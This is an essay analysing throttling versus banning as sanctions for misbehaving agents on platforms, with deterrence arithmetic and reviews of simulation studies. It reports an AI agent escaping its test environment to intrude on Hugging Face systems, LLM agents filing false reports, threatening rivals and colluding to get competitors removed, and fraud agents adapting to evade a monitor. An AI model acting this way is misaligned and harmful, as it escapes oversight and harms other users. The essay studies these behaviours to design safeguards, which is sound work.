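# Throttling versus exclusion as sanctions for misbehaving agents on shared platforms

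## What throttling and exclusion do to an agent

Both people and programs use online platforms. Bots repair pages on Wikipedia, crawlers copy websites, automated traders buy and sell, and language-model agents, in which a large language model chooses the actions, post and browse under their own accounts. An agent here is any program that acts on a platform with some autonomy. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and can repair, stop or replace it. When an agent breaks a rule or malfunctions, the platform can throttle it, which means letting it continue at a reduced rate or with reduced influence. The platform can also exclude it, which means cutting off its access altogether, either temporarily or permanently.

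A rate limit caps the number of actions an account may take in a given time. Many platforms set one for everybody, and a tighter one can serve as a penalty. A cooldown is a fixed wait before an agent may act again, such as half an hour between posts or eight days after an offence. Suspension is complete loss of access until a set time or until a stated condition is met, such as the operator fixing a bug. Exclusion, or a ban, is removal from the platform with no set end. These measures overlap. A cooldown that covers every kind of action is a timed suspension, and a limit of one action a year is close to a ban.

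### The token bucket

The simplest rate limit is a count per day. Its weakness is the boundary between days: an account with an allowance of 100 can take 100 actions just before midnight and another 100 just after. The token bucket, a rule from network engineering, avoids this. Each account has a bucket that holds at most *b* tokens, the burst allowance, and gains *r* tokens per unit of time, the refill rate. Every action uses up one token. When the bucket is empty, further actions fail or wait, and tokens that arrive at a full bucket are lost. In any period of length *t* the account can therefore take at most

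*b* + *rt*

actions. An Emory University course page derives the bound for network traffic by counting tokens: the most an account can hold at the start is a full bucket, and only *rt* more can arrive before the end. With a burst allowance of 20 and a refill of 5 an hour, an agent that has been idle can act 20 times at once, 140 times in a day and 860 times in a week. Over long periods the burst hardly matters and the refill rate sets the total.

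The same formula appears in an Internet standard, *Specification of the Controlled-Load Network Element Service* (Wroclawski, 1997), which defines a service for data flows that stay within *rT* + *b*. When some flows exceed that limit, network equipment must maintain the promised service for the others and still try to forward the excess if there is spare capacity. Under the standard, designers should also not assume that excess traffic is unusual or a sign of error. The limit only shares out capacity, so exceeding it carries no blame. A platform can use the same mechanism as a penalty by lowering *b* or *r* for one account. A smaller *b* stops sudden floods, and a smaller *r* cuts the volume over weeks.

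### Deterrence and containment

How much a lower rate limit achieves depends on why the agent misbehaves. A malicious agent does harm because its operator wants it to, as with spam or fraud. A faulty agent does harm that nobody intended, like a bot stuck in a loop that posts the same comment all night. A greedy agent does nothing wrong in any single action but uses so much of a shared resource that others don't get enough. A rate limit is close to a full remedy for greed, because the agent does no more damage once it can't crowd out the others. A faulty agent needs to be repaired, and the platform needs to limit the damage until it is. Malicious agents are harder to deal with, because the operator may weigh the penalty against the gain or come back under another name.

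Real cases can be hard to classify. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment in July 2026 and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days. To Hugging Face, this was a sustained intrusion, but no person had directed the individual steps, and the agent was still trying to solve the benchmark OpenAI had given it.

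A platform can often act before it knows which kind of agent it faces, because sanctions work in two ways. Deterrence prevents violations by making the agent or its operator expect a penalty. Containment limits the harm an agent can do, whether or not it responds to penalties. In a typology of sanctions for systems that mix people and software, Nardin et al. similarly distinguish punishment, which penalises the target to prevent future violations, from incapacitation, which makes a violation impossible for a limited period. Their example of incapacitation is an energy broker who may not sign new contracts for up to 30 days. The broker presumably loses income during that time too, so one measure can both deter and contain. The typology also includes guidance, which means telling the target how to comply and may be enough for a faulty agent with a willing operator.

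Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, distinguish rules that a system makes impossible to break from rules that agents can break but are penalized for breaking. A rate limit that a server enforces on everyone is the first kind. It doesn't need to deter agents, because none can exceed it. Cooldowns, suspensions and bans usually follow an offence, and with these it matters a good deal who bears the loss.

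### Why the penalty has to reach the operator

Deterrence works only on someone who expects the penalty and wants to avoid it. DeBardeleben argues that today's AI agents mostly do not meet that description. A large language model often retains nothing between calls unless developers store the history and feed it back in. Suppose a platform suspends such an agent for spamming on Monday and readmits it on Wednesday. The operator's software opens a new session with the same model, the same instructions and no record of the suspension, so the spam is likely to resume. The suspension can change this only if the operator responds by rewriting the instructions, adding the penalty to the agent's stored notes, fixing the code or switching the agent off. The operator has a motive to do so, having lost two days of the agent's earnings or output.

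Memory alone would not ensure that a sanction deters an agent. DeBardeleben distinguishes predicting a consequence from bearing one. An agent in charge of a physics simulation may predict that a looser numerical tolerance will hide an error, and still choose it if the deployment rewards finishing the job strongly enough. This distinction is persuasive for penalties imposed after the job ends, but less so for penalties imposed during it. If an agent is warned mid-task that one more violation will lock it out for an hour, complying helps it finish the task, so the warning can work even if the agent has no career or reputation to protect. Short, announced cooldowns may therefore influence an agent's behavior within a session even when nothing carries over to the next.

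DeBardeleben grants that future agents might bear penalties in a fuller sense if they came to have a lasting interest in their own operation or reputation, but doubts that anyone should build this in on purpose, since such a system might resist shutdown or conceal its defects. *How to Count AIs* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that penalties on people will solve only a small share of the problems, partly because people often lack information about an AI's true goals, and that law will have to give incentives to the agents themselves. That would require "thick" identity, the paper's term for the ability to pick out discrete agents with stable, coherent goals and attribute actions to them. "Thin" identity only ties an agent to a human who can answer for it. An account registered to a person provides thin identity, so on most platforms sanctions still deter misbehavior through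 the loss to the operator.

### How large a penalty has to be

Let *g* be the gain from a violation, *p* the chance that the platform detects and sanctions it, and *S* the loss that the sanction inflicts. An operator who weighs gains and losses has no reason to allow the violation when

*pS* ≥ *g*.

Yan and colleagues describe simulated agents that explicitly compare the expected value of obeying a norm with that of breaking it, given the penalty and the probability of detection.

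Suppose an agent's access to a platform is worth 10 a day to its operator, a violation gains the operator 40, and the platform catches half of all violations. To deter violations, the sanction for each one caught must take away at least 40 ÷ 0.5 = 80. An eight-day cooldown does this, as do sixteen days at half rate, at a loss of 5 a day. A ban takes away all future use. If the operator expected another year on the platform, the ban takes away 3,650, about 46 times what deterrence requires.

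The surplus becomes harmful when the platform makes a false positive, which means sanctioning an agent that broke no rule. If the platform sanctions 10 honest agents by mistake, they lose a total of 800 under the cooldown and 36,500 under the ban.

| Sanction | Loss to one agent | Loss to 10 agents sanctioned by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-day cooldown | 80 | 800 |
| Sixteen days at half rate | 80 | 800 |
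| Ban with a year of use ahead | 3,650 | 36,500 |

Mistaken sanctions also weaken deterrence. If an agent that obeys the rules still faces a chance *q* of a sanction, obeying reduces its risk by only *p* − *q*, and the condition becomes (*p* − *q*)*S* ≥ *g*. With *q* at 10%, the loss *S* has to rise from 80 to 100, which equals ten days of cooldown.

The mild sanction works better in this example because detection is good. If the platform caught only 2% of violations, the loss needed to deter them would be 2,000, or 200 days without access. At about 1.1%, even the year-long ban would be barely enough. A platform that rarely catches violators therefore has a good reason to use severe sanctions, though better detection would deter violations with far less harm to innocent agents.

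Treating eight days without access as equivalent to sixteen days at half rate also assumes that access loses value in proportion to the rate. An agent that never used more than a third of its allowance loses nothing when the platform halves it, while a trading agent whose orders are worthless if they arrive a minute late may lose nearly everything. Unlike a suspended agent, one running at half rate can also still break rules during its sixteen days.

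*S* can even be zero if an agent doesn't want access, in which case losing it is no deterrent. Blackledge, Papaoikonomou and colleagues study simulated groups whose survival depends on everyone taking part. They point out that exclusion can be an ineffective sanction against members who do not contribute, because being excluded looks the same as not participating.

### Cheap replacements and single disastrous actions

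Suppose now that the operator can open a new account, a replacement identity, for 5. An operator facing an eight-day cooldown worth 80 would pay 5 and carry on. The most that any sanction can take away is therefore 5, so the expected loss is 2.50, while the violation still gains 40. People often raise this objection against bans, but it applies equally to throttling, since anyone who would pay 5 to escape a loss of 3,650 would also pay 5 to escape a loss of 80. If a replacement costs *c*, the effective loss is the smaller of *S* and *c*, and no sanction of any length can deter the violation unless *c* is at least *g*/*p*, which is 80 here.

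AI agents make it easier to evade a sanction by opening a new account. The operator can run the same software under the new account, and the agent need not sound like its predecessor, since many models, as *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes, can take on many different personas on demand. Platforms can discourage this by requiring deposits or identity checks, or by restricting every new account for a while. An honest agent with years of history and a good reputation cannot recover them by opening a new account, so it bears the full effect of a mistaken sanction, while a spammer with a disposable account loses almost nothing when sanctioned.

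Containment does not depend on anyone's calculations. If no single action does more harm than *h*, a token bucket keeps the total harm in time *t* below *h*(*b* + *rt*). Suppose a faulty bot makes 1,000 harmful edits a day and the platform limits it to 50. If three days pass before someone stops the bot, volunteers have 150 edits to undo instead of 3,000, a reduction of 95%. Throttling works here because each edit does little harm and is easy to reverse. But any limit that lets the agent act at all also allows a single catastrophic action, such as deleting a database or publishing private records.

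A ban that follows such an action also comes too late, though it prevents a second disaster. Restricting that kind of action beforehand helps prevent the first, for example by denying the agent permission to delete or by requiring a person to approve each deletion. DeBardeleben argues more generally that trust in an agent should depend on what it can change and how hard the change is to undo. An assistant that only reads and summarises logs needs much less control than one with credentials to alter a simulation and submit jobs, regardless of how fast either one works.

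### Graduated sanctions

So far the penalty has been a single fixed amount. Platforms more often use escalating penalties, starting with a warning or a short cooldown and ending with a ban. The best-known case for this approach comes from research on farmers and villagers. In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) examined communities in Switzerland, Japan, Spain and the Philippines that had shared pastures, forests or irrigation water for generations without ruining them. One feature they shared was graduated sanctions, penalties that start mild and grow with the number or gravity of violations. The harshest penalty was banishment, and irrigation societies in the Philippines could suspend or expel members and confiscate their land. The first penalties, however, were surprisingly low.

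Ostrom's explanation starts from what the political scientist Margaret Levi had named quasi-voluntary compliance, in which people choose to follow a rule as long as they believe that most others follow it too, and those who do not can be coerced. Among such people, an occasional offender is often someone in unusual difficulty, such as a farmer with a failing crop who takes water out of turn. Even without a penalty, getting caught stops the violation, does some damage to the offender's reputation, and shows that others who try the same will probably be caught, which makes the offender more confident that the rule holds for everyone. A small fine is enough of a reminder, while a large one may breed resentment and make the person less willing to comply in future. Penalties increase for repeated violations because these threaten everybody's confidence in the rule.

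A program does not feel resentment, though its operator may. Another reason to start with a mild sanction applies more directly to agents. A single violation is weak evidence of whether an agent is malicious, faulty or the victim of a bad detector, and a mild sanction does little harm if it turns out to be wrong. Repeated violations provide better evidence. If a detector wrongly flags an honest agent in 5% of monthly checks, and its errors are independent, only one honest agent in 8,000 will be flagged three months in a row. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because a detector that mistakes an agent's normal behaviour for a violation will do so every month.

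Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, models the ladder with a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does. If both cooperate they serve one year each in jail, if both defect they serve two, and a lone defector goes free while the other serves three. Harré adds a counter *k* of each player's past defections and lengthens the sentence for a new defection by λ*k* years, where λ sets the severity. Without the added penalty, defecting always saves exactly one year, so cooperating is always better once λ*k* exceeds 1. With λ at 0.4, this happens when the counter reaches three. The counter can also decay over time, so that old defections stop counting.

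The model also shows how a ladder of sanctions can fail. The ladder depends on a counter that a replacement identity resets to zero. Ostrom's villagers could not replace their identities, because they farmed the same plots year after year, expected their children to inherit them, and knew a great deal about one another's circumstances. Ostrom called the list of common features speculative and declined to treat any of them as strictly necessary. A simulation by Zosh et al., in *Evolving Sustainable Institutions*, gives some reason for that caution. Graduated fines emerged when a central planner set the policy and could not redistribute the money, but only if the agents relied on similarity when making decisions. When the planner could redistribute the fines, draconian penalties emerged instead. Agents who voted for representatives managed the shared resource fairly well without graduated penalties.

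Ostrom also describes a case where mild sanctions would have been a mistake. During a severe drought in the Japanese village of Shiwa, a single breach of the dikes could do great harm to others and bring the culprit a large gain. All the adult men patrolled the dikes every night, watching one another, until the emergency had passed, rather than relying on a scale of fines. An agent under a rate limit can likewise do catastrophic harm with a single permitted action, so that action itself has to be prevented.

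### Recovery and honesty

A mild first penalty helps a wrongly sanctioned agent only if the agent can recover from it. Recoverability is how easily and fully a sanctioned agent can regain its former standing. A cooldown is easy to recover from because it ends automatically. An agent suspended until its operator fixes a fault can recover if someone is available to confirm the repair. An excluded agent can only appeal, if an appeal process exists. Even an agent that regains access may not fully recover if it returns with a lower rating or a permanent mark on its record.

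Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, used timed suspensions and avoided the word "ban" because it wanted people to come back, its co-founder Jeff Atwood explains in Coding Horror's *Suspension, Ban or Hellban?*. A first suspension lasted 1 to 7 days, and the length grew exponentially with each further one. Penalties that grow this way quickly become severe. If each suspension were twice as long as the last and the first lasted seven days, the seventh would last more than a year.

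These suspensions were public, and Atwood complains that they led to endless discussion of who had been suspended and whether it was fair. This raises the question of how honest a platform should be about a sanction, meaning whether it tells the agent or its operator that a restriction exists, what it is, why it was imposed and when it ends. An announced sanction includes that information. A silent one takes effect without notice, so posts reach fewer readers or requests fail with no reason given. A disguised one uses false signals to make the restriction look like something else. Atwood lists several disguised sanctions. A "hellbanned" user sees their own posts as normal, but nobody else can see them. A "slowbanned" user gets very slow page loads, which is throttling made to look like a bad server. An "errorbanned" user gets random faults and missing pages.

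Large communities have used such tricks, according to Coding Horror. One clear advantage is that an operator who does not know about the sanction has no reason to open a replacement account. Nardin et al. mention avoiding retaliation as another motive for sanctions that the target does not notice. However, these sanctions do not deter, because the condition *pS* ≥ *g* depends on what the operator expects, and a penalty that looks like a slow server does not raise anyone's expectation of being caught. Nardin et al. also note that the target cannot easily connect an unnoticeable sanction with the action that caused it.

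Hiding a sanction weakens deterrence, which may be acceptable for malicious agents because deterrence has often failed already when accounts are easy to replace. It is a bad trade for faulty agents, whose operators could fix the bug the same day if they received a notice. An operator who sees only timeouts will look for the problem in the network, and software often retries failed requests automatically, so a disguised error can increase the load the platform was trying to reduce. Atwood found the secret methods disingenuous but hard to argue with. Discourse, the forum software company he co-founded, came out against them in *Slowban or errorban?*, saying it had no plans to build slowbans, errorbans or hellbans into its product. European Union law now requires some disclosure, so the choice there is no longer entirely the platform's.

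## Permanent removal in simulated agent populations

In a simulation, researchers can apply the same sanction to hundreds of agents and count how many of them had broken a rule. Ye and Steinhardt (2026) did this for permanent removal in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*. Their language-model agents competed with one another and could report rule-breaking to the platform, which used the reports to decide whom to remove. A removed agent earned nothing for the rest of the run and could not return, so the results do not account for agents that rejoin under new identities.

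### Competing for votes, customers and fish

The experiments used three environments, including social media marketing and chatbot competition. In the marketing environment, each agent advertised a product, and 64 simulated users each voted for their favorite post or abstained. An agent's reward was the number of votes it got. In the chatbot environment, two agents answered the same request, five simulated users voted, and the winner earned one point. The marketers had to follow rules adapted from Meta's advertising policies, and the chatbots had to follow rules adapted from OpenAI's usage policies.

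In the fishery, each agent can take up to 100 fish a round from a lake that starts with 3,000, under rules adapted from a United Nations code for responsible fishing. If fewer than 100 fish remain, the fishery closes for good. Under the growth formula, the stock grows by at most 225 fish a round, so even three agents fishing at the limit take more than the lake can sustain.

Runs lasted up to 15 rounds and ended early if the fishery collapsed or fewer than two agents remained. There were 16, 32 or 64 agents in the marketing and chatbot environments and 4 to 20 in the fishery, half of them good and half bad. For some of the bad agents, Ye and Steinhardt finetuned a Qwen3 model, training it further on a small set of examples of bad advice and insecure code. These examples are unrelated to advertising or fishing but can make a model misbehave more generally. The good counterparts of these agents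 received the same amount of training on good advice and secure code. Other bad agents were created by prompting. The mildest prompt told them to win at all costs and did not mention reporting, a stronger one hinted that they could use the enforcement system to eliminate rivals, and the strongest explicitly told them to.

The finetuned agents resemble faulty agents, since nobody asked them to break the rules of these environments, while the prompted ones are malicious.

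### False reports as a weapon

Ye and Steinhardt began with the simplest rule, under which a single report removes an agent at once. The finetuned bad agents broke the content rules much more often than the good ones, as expected. They also filed many false reports in the marketing and chatbot environments, although nothing in their training concerned reporting. As a result, good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones. Some bad agents wrote down their motives. One planned to report a competitor because its post about a loudspeaker might be drawing customers away. In rare cases, bad agents also threatened rivals in private messages or tried to recruit others to report a third agent.

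In the fishery, the finetuned agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to the structure of the game. An agent competing for votes gains from removing any rival, whether or not that rival follows the rules. In a fishery, an agent gains most from removing a rival that overfishes, and that rival is probably breaking the rules. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, since removing a moderate fisher also leaves more fish for everyone else.

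Agents with the aggressive prompt did not make that distinction. They filed false reports in the fishery far more often than the finetuned agents did, even though their prompt never mentioned reporting. The community collapsed within three rounds because the reports removed most of the agents before the overfishing that the sanction was supposed to prevent had time to matter.

An agent that files a false report against a rival gains more if the rival is permanently removed than if it is suspended. Suppose 16 marketing agents split 64 votes evenly each round, four each. If one is removed, each of the others gets about 4.27, a gain of 0.27 votes a round. Over 14 remaining rounds that adds up to 3.7 votes, compared with 0.8 from a three-round suspension.

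The agents probably did not calculate like this, though. With 64 agents, the gain from removing one rival is about 17 times smaller, yet Ye and Steinhardt found no meaningful change in the rate of false reports as the population grew. They suggest that false reporting may benefit agents whenever the platform allows it, or that current models don't adjust their strategy to how intense the competition is. If the second explanation is right, shorter penalties would not reduce the number of false reports much, but each report would do less damage.

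The abuse also appeared when Ye and Steinhardt repeated the experiment with GPT-OSS-120B. With Qwen3, the abuse grew when they increased the finetuning data from 10,000 to 20,000 examples.

### Five ways to decide whom to remove

The simple rule, called Naive, was the starting point for four others. All five end in permanent removal but differ in how they treat the evidence.

Under Checked, a small language model reviews each report, using the target's visible actions over the last three rounds and the reporter's stated reason. The platform removes the target only if the model finds a clear violation. An agent whose report is rejected loses nothing and can file another in the next round. Under Backfire, the platform also removes the reporter whenever the model rejects a report.

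RepVote gives every agent a reputation as a reporter. If the verifier has confirmed *v* of an agent's reports and rejected *f*, its reputation is

ρ = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*).

A newcomer therefore starts with a reputation of 2/3, as if it had already filed two valid reports and one false one. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to the target's suspicion score, and the verifier checks the case only when that score reaches 2/3, so one report from a newcomer is enough to trigger a check. After the check, each contributing reporter's reputation goes up or down, and the suspicion score returns to zero.

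EscRepVote uses the same procedure but makes false reports increasingly expensive. The first counts three times as much as a valid report, the second six times and the third nine times:

ρ = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + 3(1 + 2 + … + *f*)).

The following table shows this calculation for an agent that starts by filing only false reports, and the number of valid reports it would then need to regain a newcomer's standing.

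| False reports | Reputation, RepVote | Reputation, EscRepVote | Valid reports to recover, RepVote | Valid reports to recover, EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 4 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 6 | 36 |

After one false report under EscRepVote, an agent's reports are each worth 0.33, half as much as a newcomer's, so it takes two reports of that weight to trigger a check. This also slows recovery, because reputation changes only when a check takes place, and the agent depends partly on others reporting the same target to trigger one.

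The escalating penalty is meant to prevent what Ye and Steinhardt call reputation laundering, in which an agent files enough honest reports to offset its false ones. Under RepVote, an agent can lie in up to a third of its reports indefinitely, or 100 out of 300, and still keep a newcomer's standing. A fixed penalty of three for each false report would lower that limit to 42, and the escalating penalty lowers it to nine.

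The same formula eventually lowers the reputation of honest agents too, because old errors never stop counting. An agent that is wrong in one report out of 20 keeps a newcomer's reputation for roughly its first 100 reports, but by the thousandth it has fallen to 0.20. Under RepVote it would settle at 0.95. Runs of 15 rounds are too short for this to matter much. On a platform that operates for years, old errors would have to stop counting at some point, as they can in Harré's model of lengthening sentences.

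### What the scores measure

Ye and Steinhardt compared the five mechanisms by tracking the true positive rate (the share of rule-breaking agents removed so far) and the false positive rate (the share of rule-abiding agents removed so far) in each run. Plotting the first against the second, round by round, gives a curve, which would follow the diagonal if the platform removed agents at random. Each mechanism's score, called normalized AUC (area under the curve), is the area under its curve divided by the area under the diagonal over the same range of false positive rates.

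If a platform removes 60% of the bad agents and 20% of the good ones, and the curve is a straight line, the area under the curve is ½ × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.06. The area under the diagonal is ½ × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the score is 3. A score of 1 is no better than chance, and below 1 the platform tends to remove good agents faster than bad ones. The highest possible score falls as the platform removes more good agents, from 10 if it has removed a fifth of them by the end to 2 if it has removed them all.

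| Environment and type of bad agent | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing, finetuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Marketing, aggressive prompt | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing, hint to abuse reports | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Marketing, told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots, finetuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
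| Chatbots, aggressive prompt | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbots, hint to abuse reports | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots, told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery, finetuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishery, aggressive prompt | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishery, hint to abuse reports | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
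| Fishery, told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

Removing every reported agent was worse than removing agents at random in five of the twelve settings. Adding the verifier improved the score in eleven settings and made no visible difference in the other. EscRepVote came first or second in eleven, and its lowest score was 1.77. It used less of the verifier's time than Checked in eight settings, because many reports never reached the threshold.

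Backfire ranked first most often, five times, and scored highest in most of the settings where prompts encouraged abuse. It also had the worst result in the table, 0.72 for chatbots with finetuned bad agents. RepVote had the highest score in the table, 7.65, in the fishery, where the finetuned agents mostly told the truth.

Small gaps in the table mean little. For chatbots with the aggressive prompt, the same version of EscRepVote scored 3.93 in the table, with eight random seeds per setting, and 3.13 in a separate test with four. That difference is much larger than EscRepVote's lead over Backfire for those chatbots.

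The score also does not measure how often an agent committed violations, which matters for choosing between sanctions. Ye and Steinhardt count an agent as a violator if their judge, another language model, found one clear violation in any round. Permanently removing an agent for a single misleading advertisement therefore counts as a success, just like removing one that deceives people every round. The score also does not depend on how much harm a removal prevented or how many rounds an innocent agent lost.

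### Removing false reporters or discounting them

When an agent's report fails the check, Backfire removes the agent permanently, while EscRepVote lets it keep posting, answering or fishing but gives its later reports less weight. EscRepVote therefore throttles the agent by reducing its influence, and only in reporting, the kind of action it misused. The contrast between the two is the closest these experiments come to comparing throttling with exclusion.

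EscRepVote scored higher in seven settings and Backfire in five, all of which had prompts that hinted at or demanded the abuse of reports. In those five settings, a false report is good evidence of a bad agent, and removing the agent that filed it is usually right. Elsewhere, good agents also make mistakes, and the small verifier sometimes rejects a correct report. In the marketing environment with aggressive prompts, both mechanisms had removed about the same share of bad agents by the end, but Backfire had removed roughly twice the share of good ones.

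The two mechanisms differ in when a report triggers verification, as well as in how severe their penalties are. Backfire sends every report to the verifier. EscRepVote sends a case there only when the weighted reports against an agent reach the threshold, so accusations from discredited agents often don't reach the verifier. This filter protects innocent agents from the verifier's mistakes, however their accusers are penalized, and could account for much of the steadiness that might otherwise be credited to EscRepVote's gentler penalty.

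Backfire and Checked allow a cleaner comparison. Both send every report to the same verifier, but only Backfire removes a reporter whose report is rejected. Backfire scored higher in nine of the twelve settings, so removing false reporters was usually better than leaving them unpunished. For chatbots with finetuned bad agents, however, removal lowered the score from 1.89 to 0.72. The experiments did not include a version that checked every report and gave false reporters a mild penalty, which would show how much the severity of the penalty matters.

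The simulations also provide little evidence about deterrence, because the agents knew little about the penalties. The instructions stated that reports could get the target banned, but Backfire's agents were not told that a false report could get the reporter banned, and EscRepVote's agents were not told that reputations existed. Each round, agents received a list of newly banned agents, but not who had reported whom or whose reports the platform had verified. The marketing instructions referred to account suspension, although the penalty was permanent. Any effect the mechanisms had probably came mostly from containing bad agents, by removing them or ignoring their reports. An operator who knew the formulas might behave better, or might look for the easiest way around them.

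### Bans by a central monitor

False reports do much less harm if agents cannot start a removal. In *When AI Agents Collude Online*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) left the decision to a monitor. Their simulated social network had 100 benign agents and 10 malicious ones instructed to persuade the others to transfer money. The monitor, the language model DeepSeek-V3, read public posts and comments, gave each agent a risk score between 0 and 1, and removed those above a threshold.

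When the malicious agents also ran on DeepSeek-V3, the monitor detected about three quarters of them and flagged no benign agents. Bans reduced the share of benign agents that lost money from 15% to 3% in that test, and from 10% to 2% when the malicious agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Ren and colleagues then ran five rounds of bans, removing 20% of the malicious agents each time. The remaining malicious agents adapted their behaviour between rounds. The monitor's recall, the share of malicious agents it detected, fell from roughly 90% to about 75%. The monitor again removed no benign agents.

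This is a much better record than any of the reporting mechanisms achieved, but the task was easier. The malicious agents had a single criminal purpose and the benign ones simulated ordinary users, so there were no borderline cases such as a pushy but lawful salesman. A clean result for 100 agents also doesn't rule out a meaningful error rate. If the monitor wrongly banned 3% of benign agents, and its errors were independent, it would still make no mistakes on 100 of them about one time in 20. On a platform with a million honest agents, a 3% error rate would mean 30,000 wrongful bans.

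The same study tested two alternatives that removed no agents. Warning labels on fraudulent posts and in private chats reduced the share of victims from 15% to 10%, although the labels on posts appeared only halfway through each run, so the comparison with bans is uneven. When all the benign agents shared warnings about fraud with one another, the share fell to 2%, slightly lower than with bans. Fraud can therefore be sharply reduced without excluding anyone, at least when potential victims are willing to put effort into warning others.

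### Peers that punish the wrong agents

The false reports in Ye and Steinhardt's experiments mostly came from agents that someone had set up to misbehave. Ordinary models can also sanction the wrong agent. The evidence comes from the public goods game, a standard experiment on cooperation. Four players each receive 20 tokens a round and choose how many to put into a common pot. Each player then gets 0.4 tokens for every token in the pot, so the group gains when everyone contributes, but each player earns more by holding back. In one version, players can then punish one another, spending one token to take three from someone else. Among people, punishment usually raises contributions because players punish those who hold back.

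Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran this version with Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes. Agents that contributed *more* received more punishment in the models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The effect was largest at 1.5 billion, where each extra token contributed was associated with 0.62 more punishment. It was close to zero at 0.5 and 3 billion, and it reversed in the largest model, at 32 billion, which mainly punished low contributors, as people tend to do.

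Retaliation does not explain the pattern. Punishment received in one round had almost no correlation with punishment given in the next. In two of the three models, high contributors received more punishment even in the first round, when there was no earlier punishment to retaliate for.

The option to punish did not improve cooperation at any model size. Final contributions fell by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, whereas they rose by about 12 in the human experiments Teo used as a benchmark. This finding is firmer than the targeting result, which Teo treats as secondary because it changed direction with model size and shifted with the wording of the instructions. Qwen 2.5 is also an old model family by now.

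Later work with more model families supports the firmer finding. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) compared games with and without punishment in nine models. Final contributions were significantly lower with punishment in four of them, and they tended to fall most in the models that spent most on punishment. Two models never punished anyone, and their contributions did not change. The results don't establish which agents were punished, so they don't settle whether newer models choose their targets better.

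These punishments were fines, so a misdirected one took a few tokens from its target. If the same models could trigger permanent removal, the same error would remove the most cooperative members from the platform.

Simulated agents rarely approved removals when they had to vote on them. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) describes a simulation in which five agents share a fishery, write their own laws as short programs, and vote on them after seeing a preview of the effects. Catch limits, which are rate limits for every agent, made up 46.6% of proposals, and 35.4% of them passed. Laws whose preview named an agent to be exiled made up 16.9% of proposals, and only 1.6% of them passed.

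About a third of these exile laws came from the version of the game in which the lake could not feed all five agents. Removing an agent there reduces the demand for fish whether or not that agent broke a rule, so the votes are weak evidence of how agents would treat an offender. One of Rehm's tests is more relevant to that question. Some voters read a note saying that removal requires a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, none of which existed in the case before them. Their approval of removing another agent fell by 28 percentage points. Telling voters that the removed agent would not survive lowered approval by only 10 points. A platform that lets agents take part in sanctions might therefore prevent some wrongful removals by stating what evidence a removal requires, although this would do little to restrain agents that want their rivals gone.

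### The untested choice between temporary and permanent penalties

None of these experiments compares a temporary penalty with a permanent one for the same offence, so they can't show whether exclusion prevents more harm than suspension, or by how much. If Ye and Steinhardt's platform wrongly removed an agent after round 3, the agent would lose 12 rounds, compared with three under a three-round suspension. But that suspension would also let a real violator return with nine rounds left. These runs can't show what it would do then, because removed agents never return.

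Ye and Steinhardt's agents would be reasonable subjects for testing temporary penalties. Each keeps its five most recent rounds in view, so a returning agent could connect the penalty with what it had done, provided the platform explained it. Ye and Steinhardt suggest throttling and temporary suspension as penalties for future work. They expect both to suit ambiguous evidence better than permanent removal and to make false positives less harmful, but also to weaken the incentive to obey. They call the size of that trade-off an open question.

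Graduated sanctions for agents are also untested. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes a protocol for knowledge bases that several agents maintain together, with a ladder of escalating penalties on top of a reputation system. In simulations of 500 rounds, no agent reached the ladder's first sanction. The runs were too short for violations to add up, particularly because the reputation system had already reduced the influence of misbehaving agents. Reduced influence may make harsher penalties unnecessary in many cases, but the simulations did not include an agent that builds up a high reputation and then turns malicious, which is the case where a ladder would be needed most.

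## Temporary suspension in two simulated markets

Two studies from the first half of 2026 included temporary suspension in simulated markets. In one, language models run competing firms, and a regulator can warn a firm, fine it or stop it from producing for a few rounds. In the other, scripted agents trade with each other, and the platform freezes any agent whose measured harm gets too high.

### How two firms divide a market

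In a Cournot market, named after the economist who described it in 1838, firms decide how much to produce and the price depends on the total. A firm that floods the market lowers the price for everyone, including itself. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, studied a version with two firms and two products. The price of each product is

*P* = α − *Q*/β

where *Q* is the two firms' combined output of it.

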